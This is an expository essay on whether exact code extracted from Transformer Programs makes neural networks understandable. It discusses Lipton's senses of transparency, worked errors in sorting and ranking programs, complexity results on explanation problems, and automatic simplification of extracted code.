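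So the constraints are unnecessary for some small networks that generalize to longer inputs, and the code can be much shorter without them. But of these approaches, only training with the constraints guarantees an exact program regardless of what the network learns.

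## Whether exact code amounts to understanding

A Transformer Program comes with code that gives the same answers as the trained network, and Friedman and colleagues take this as a reason to call such networks easier to interpret than ordinary ones. The argument behind this has three premises:

1. The code computes exactly what the network computes.
2. A person can read each line of the code.
3. Anyone who can read each line can understand the whole.

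If all three premises hold, anyone who has the code can understand the network. Friedman and colleagues do not state this so strongly, and they have doubts about long programs, but the case for constrained training depends on something like it. Exact conversion establishes the first premise, at least for the hard model, but the other two are less certain.

### Exact code that explains nothing

A Python script of a network's matrix multiplications is exact, and a programmer can easily follow a line such as `x = x + relu(x @ W1) @ W2`. But understanding the line also requires knowing what its variables stand for, and nobody can name what `x` holds.

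Transformer Programs do much better here, because a variable may hold the previous token or the number of 4s in the string. But part of the problem remains, because lookup tables produce arbitrary labels and the classifier is a matrix of decimals.

A table of every input and its answer is harder to exclude. Frequency ranking, which lists a string's distinct symbols from most to least frequent, has 335,922 possible input strings of up to seven symbols, so one could write a program with a line for each:

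```
if tokens == [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4]: return [4, 3, 1]
```

Every line and variable is clear, yet frequency doesn't appear in any line. A reader might notice the pattern by comparing many lines, but that is how one would study a black box from its inputs and outputs. The table therefore satisfies the first two premises without providing the understanding that should follow according to the third.

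Even the longer of the two ranking programs that Lee and colleagues analyzed is much shorter than such a table. It has 2,145 lines, or one for every 157 strings, so it must use some regularities in the task. But it gets most complete answers wrong, and one cannot tell from its length whether those regularities amount to a method for ranking.

### Three senses of understanding a model

People mean different things when they call a model interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three kinds of transparency.

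A model is *simulatable* if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that this can depend on the size of the whole model or only on the work needed for one answer. For example, a large decision tree may have thousands of branches, but a single decision follows only one short path.

A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A node in a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

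*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training algorithm, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution. Transformer Programs lack this kind of transparency because different random starts produce very different programs. Later surveys, including *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), use the term for the procedure by which the finished model gets from input to output. Below, a model's "method" means that procedure.

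A model can be easy to describe but too large to work through by hand. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* describes a classifier that copies the class of the most similar stored example. Its method fits in one sentence, but with a million stored examples nobody could work out an answer by hand.

| Model | Can a person work out one answer? | Is it clear what each part holds? | Can anyone state the method? |
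|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar of a million examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary transformer printed as Python | No | No | Rarely |
| Table of every input and answer | Yes | Yes | It has none beyond lookup |
| In-context learning program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The in-context learning program of Friedman and colleagues does well by every measure, but it has only two heads. The three-line programs that Huang and colleagues recovered from ordinary transformers also do well, although they need not match the network exactly. Exactness and understanding can therefore each occur without the other.

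Long programs are harder to simulate. The 2,145-line ranking program has 64 attention heads and 32 lookup tables, each of which runs at eight positions, making 768 steps. The classifier then adds up contributions from 99 variables for each of seven possible outputs. At ten seconds per step or addition, working out one output symbol would take a person about four hours. At the same pace, the multiplications for a single position in an ordinary transformer with two million weights would take more than seven months. Still, nobody could keep the program's whole calculation in mind, and Lipton warns that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

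### A sorting program made of hints

The 300-line sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined has two layers of four heads each and is more than 99% accurate. One head in the first layer uses this predicate:

| Query position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching token** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At positions 1 and 2, the head looks for a 1 anywhere in the string. At positions 3 to 6, it looks for a 4. If it finds the symbol, the classifier makes that symbol more likely as the output there. Take the string 4, 1, 3, 0, 2, 1:

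| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Symbol the head finds** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Correct output** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The head favors the right symbol at only two of the six positions. It still helps because small numbers tend to come early in a sorted string and large ones late. But its predicate never compares two numbers or counts anything, and the rest of the program has to outweigh the head wherever it favors the wrong symbol.

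Friedman and colleagues also used an ordinary Python debugger to find a more elaborate pattern, in which two heads in different layers together carry a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. The researchers describe the learned solutions overall as a mixture of brittle heuristics and sensible strategies.

So a reader can explain individual heads quite well. But explaining how the whole program sorts would require a long list of such hints and their weights, because nobody has found a simpler procedure in it.

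### One wrong answer in a 2,145-line program

Besides the 2,145-line ranking program, Lee and colleagues studied a later 2,022-line program trained on different data. For the string 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, because 4 occurs four times, 3 twice and 1 once. The original program returns 4, 4, 1 and the later one returns 4, 1, 1, so each gets only the second position wrong.

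To see why, Lee and colleagues singled out one numerical head in each program and separated its contribution to the scores from all the others:

| Contribution at the second position | Correct answer, 3 | Answer the program gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Original program, which gives 4** | | |
| Number of 4s, which is 4 | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |
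| **Later program, which gives 1** | | |
| Number of 3s, which is 2 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Everything else | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| Total | 9.036 | 13.771 |

Both heads count correctly. In the original program, everything except the count favors 3 over 4 by about 0.1. The count shifts the difference by 7.1 toward 4, which puts 4 ahead.

The head applies the same rule at positions 1 and 2, and the classifier uses the same weights at every position. The count therefore favors 4 over 3 equally at both positions, although 4 is correct only at position 1. Because this head cannot distinguish the most frequent symbol from the runner-up, the program relies on other variables to do so, and they fail on this string.

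That explains one error, but the explanation is limited. In the later program, answer 4 scores 13.766, only 0.005 less than the winning answer, 1. If something ruled out answer 1, the program would output 4, which is also wrong, and explaining that error would require another trace. Lee and colleagues point out that subtracting a head's contribution from the final score does not show what would happen without the head, because later components may also use its count.

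They did not work out how either program does its ranking. A count can affect the answer both directly and through later heads and tables, and different strings take different branches. Reading the components one by one did not show how they work together.

The original network may also not have learned a general method for ranking symbols by frequency. If it had, its low sequence accuracy would be surprising. A full account of the network would have to predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

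Even a method that predicted every answer might not be the one the program uses. Sun and Toneva used six hand-written procedures for recognizing permutations. Four sort the numbers first and two look for duplicates by counting, yet all the resulting networks are at least 96% accurate. Comparing the networks' internal states clearly separated the two groups. Exact code helps because a reader can check whether the program computes the intermediate values that a proposed method requires. But Sun and Toneva note that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and exact code does not supply one.

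### Readable models and hard questions

The third premise is also questionable outside neural networks. A person can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Researchers can use complexity theory to study this gap by measuring how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model whose rules are all available.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines several questions about individual decisions. One is which part of the input is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest part that settles the answer whatever the rest contains. In the string 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the four 4s are a sufficient reason for ranking 4 first, because the other three places cannot hold four copies of another symbol. No three places are enough, since the other four could all hold 3s.

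They compared decision diagrams (a generalization of decision trees), perceptrons (which add up weighted inputs and apply a threshold) and neural networks with several layers. All of these models have yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few changes to the input would change the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
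| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is a given part of the input a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of completing a partial input give "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of the other entries, and most theorists believe none exists. The multilayer networks are never easier than the other models, which fits the usual view that they are less interpretable. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, which a person can read branch by branch.

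*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) extends this to lists and sets of if-then rules. Most of the explanation problems it studies are NP-hard in general, although some become manageable when the explanation is short or the model has few rules. Some explanations are harder to compute for sets of rules than for decision trees, even though the rules look simple.

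These results do not cover Transformer Programs, but similar difficulties must arise with them. A lookup table with two inputs can act as an AND or OR gate, and attention heads can combine symbols from different positions. A large enough Transformer Program can therefore implement any logic circuit, and deciding whether some input makes a circuit output 1 is NP-complete.

The difficulty is much greater for strings of unlimited length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies hard-attention transformers and a version of RASP in which every variable is true or false. One of its programs accepts only strings that list all the four-bit binary numbers in order, from 0000 to 1111, with an extra symbol and a separator after each. The shortest such string has 96 symbols. With 20-bit numbers, it would have about 23 million.

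A more elaborate construction yields small transformers whose shortest accepted string is doubly exponential in length. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string at all, or whether two of them accept the same strings, is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means it takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. The theorem shows that short code with simple operations can have behavior that is extremely hard to work out, though it applies to Transformer Programs only by analogy because they have a fixed maximum length.

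Questions about a whole model can be easier than questions about one answer. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) reports that, for decision trees, the global version of the smallest-sufficient-reason problem takes polynomial time, while the version for a single decision is NP-complete. Code can make some global facts easy to see, for example that no component reads a certain variable.

Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right measure of interpretability, which also depends on people. Complexity also cannot explain why nobody has recovered the ranking method, because a computer can answer most of these questions about the ranking programs by trying all 335,922 possible strings. There is still no short description of what the programs do.

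### Debugging without grasping the whole

One reply is that code can be useful even if nobody understands all of it. Programmers regularly fix errors in software that no single person could fully explain, and their debuggers also work on Transformer Programs.

The histogram program best supports this reply, because a reader who didn't understand every component could still find that it has no label for the answer 7.

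The ranking programs support the reply less strongly. Lee and colleagues added strings with tied counts to the training data before they read the code. Reading it explained particular errors but did not lead to the improvement.

It also did not reveal a simple edit. Changing the classifier weights for the count of 4s to correct the second place would also affect the first place and every other string on which the head contributes. Conventional software has the same problem when many functions share a variable, but its programmers usually chose the names and divided the work into functions with a purpose.

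Checking a program is different from debugging it. Lee and colleagues ran a network for the histogram task on every possible input, which requires no Python code. If the code is exact, a proof about the program also holds for the network. But either kind of check can succeed and still leave a person with no idea how the network produces its answers.

### A collection of features

For more complex tasks, Friedman and colleagues suggest understanding a program as a collection of feature functions, each interpretable by itself, instead of as one interpretable algorithm. In Lipton's terms, they settle for a decomposable model.

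This suits the program that finds names in news reports. One of its heads checks whether "at" or "in" comes before a word, which is sensible evidence that the word names a place. A reader can judge this head without knowing all the others.

The account works less well when the meaning of a feature depends on the other features in the model. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts who will catch flu. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

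The classifier weights in the ranking programs are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In the original program, every 4 that the head counts favors answer 4 over answer 3, but only because it lowers the score of 3 by 2.15 and the score of 4 by just 0.36. Read alone, the weight for answer 4 looks like evidence against 4. In the later program, every 3 counted lowers the score of answer 3 by 4.06 and raises that of answer 1 by 1.07, for no obvious reason in a task about frequency.

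So a reader can understand the count without knowing what role it plays. The feature account is most convincing when a feature makes sense for the task and its weights point in the expected direction. Friedman and colleagues concede that learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and they call for automatic analysis and for training methods that favor more interpretable programs.

### Testing readers

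Whether people understand such programs is partly an empirical question, which could be studied with a survey like the one in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the output of a mathematical formula and about how the formula behaves when one of its variables changes. The study used the share of correct answers to measure how well they could simulate the formula and interpret its parts.

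Nobody appears to have published a similar study of Transformer Programs. The researchers who trained the networks also wrote the existing interpretations and chose which heads and errors to present.

A good test should include strings on which the program is wrong, because someone could predict nearly all the outputs of a 99%-accurate sorting program by ignoring its code and sorting each string. It should also compare people who have the code with people who have seen only examples of the program's behavior. The original ranking program would be a good candidate, because someone who knew just the task would predict only about one complete answer in six.

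### Automatic simplification

Some methods already simplify extracted code automatically, though mostly for shorter programs. The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues provides a clear example. With clearer variable names, its program for finding the larger of the last two numbers contains these lines:

```
u = ((-0.12*current + relu(current - previous)) * -2.21) - 0.26*previous/1.02
output = 0.88*previous - 0.45*u + 0.12*current
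```

Here `relu` replaces negative numbers with zero. Each operation is elementary, but few people would recognize the purpose of these two lines. Multiplying them out gives

$$\text{output} = 0.995\,\text{previous} + 0.001\,\text{current} + 0.995\,\text{relu}(\text{current} - \text{previous})$$

If we round the coefficients, the output is the previous number plus any amount by which the current number exceeds it, so it equals the larger of the two. Zhang and colleagues simplify expressions like this with SymPy, a software library for algebra.

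Dropping variables with small output weights shortened an addition program from 34 lines to 28 and a subtraction program from 33 to 22, with no loss of accuracy. A parity program stayed at 34 lines.

Zhang and colleagues describe the aim of Transformer Programs as "faithful forward decompilation" and their own as "abstract program recovery". In this example, the rounded formula is easier to understand than the exact code because it leaves out details of the network. But rounding could also leave out a real flaw, so someone who wants to know how the network fails still needs the exact version.

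Neural networks can also write the code. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to reconstruct RASP programs from the weights of compiled transformers. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. However, every set of weights in this experiment was compiled from a short program, and a network trained on data may not implement one.

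An AI session rebuilt the networks of Mehta and colleagues from short descriptions. This was a demanding test of a summary, but AI agents had written those networks and so already knew the method. Lee and colleagues used generative AI tools to help analyze their results, but they do not report testing whether an AI system could summarize a whole ranking program.

No published work appears to have tested whether an AI system can turn a long learned Transformer Program into a short, faithful explanation of how it works. Such a test would be easy to score for the ranking programs. One could ask the system for a much shorter program, run both programs on all 335,922 strings, and count how often they agree, including on the strings where the original is wrong.
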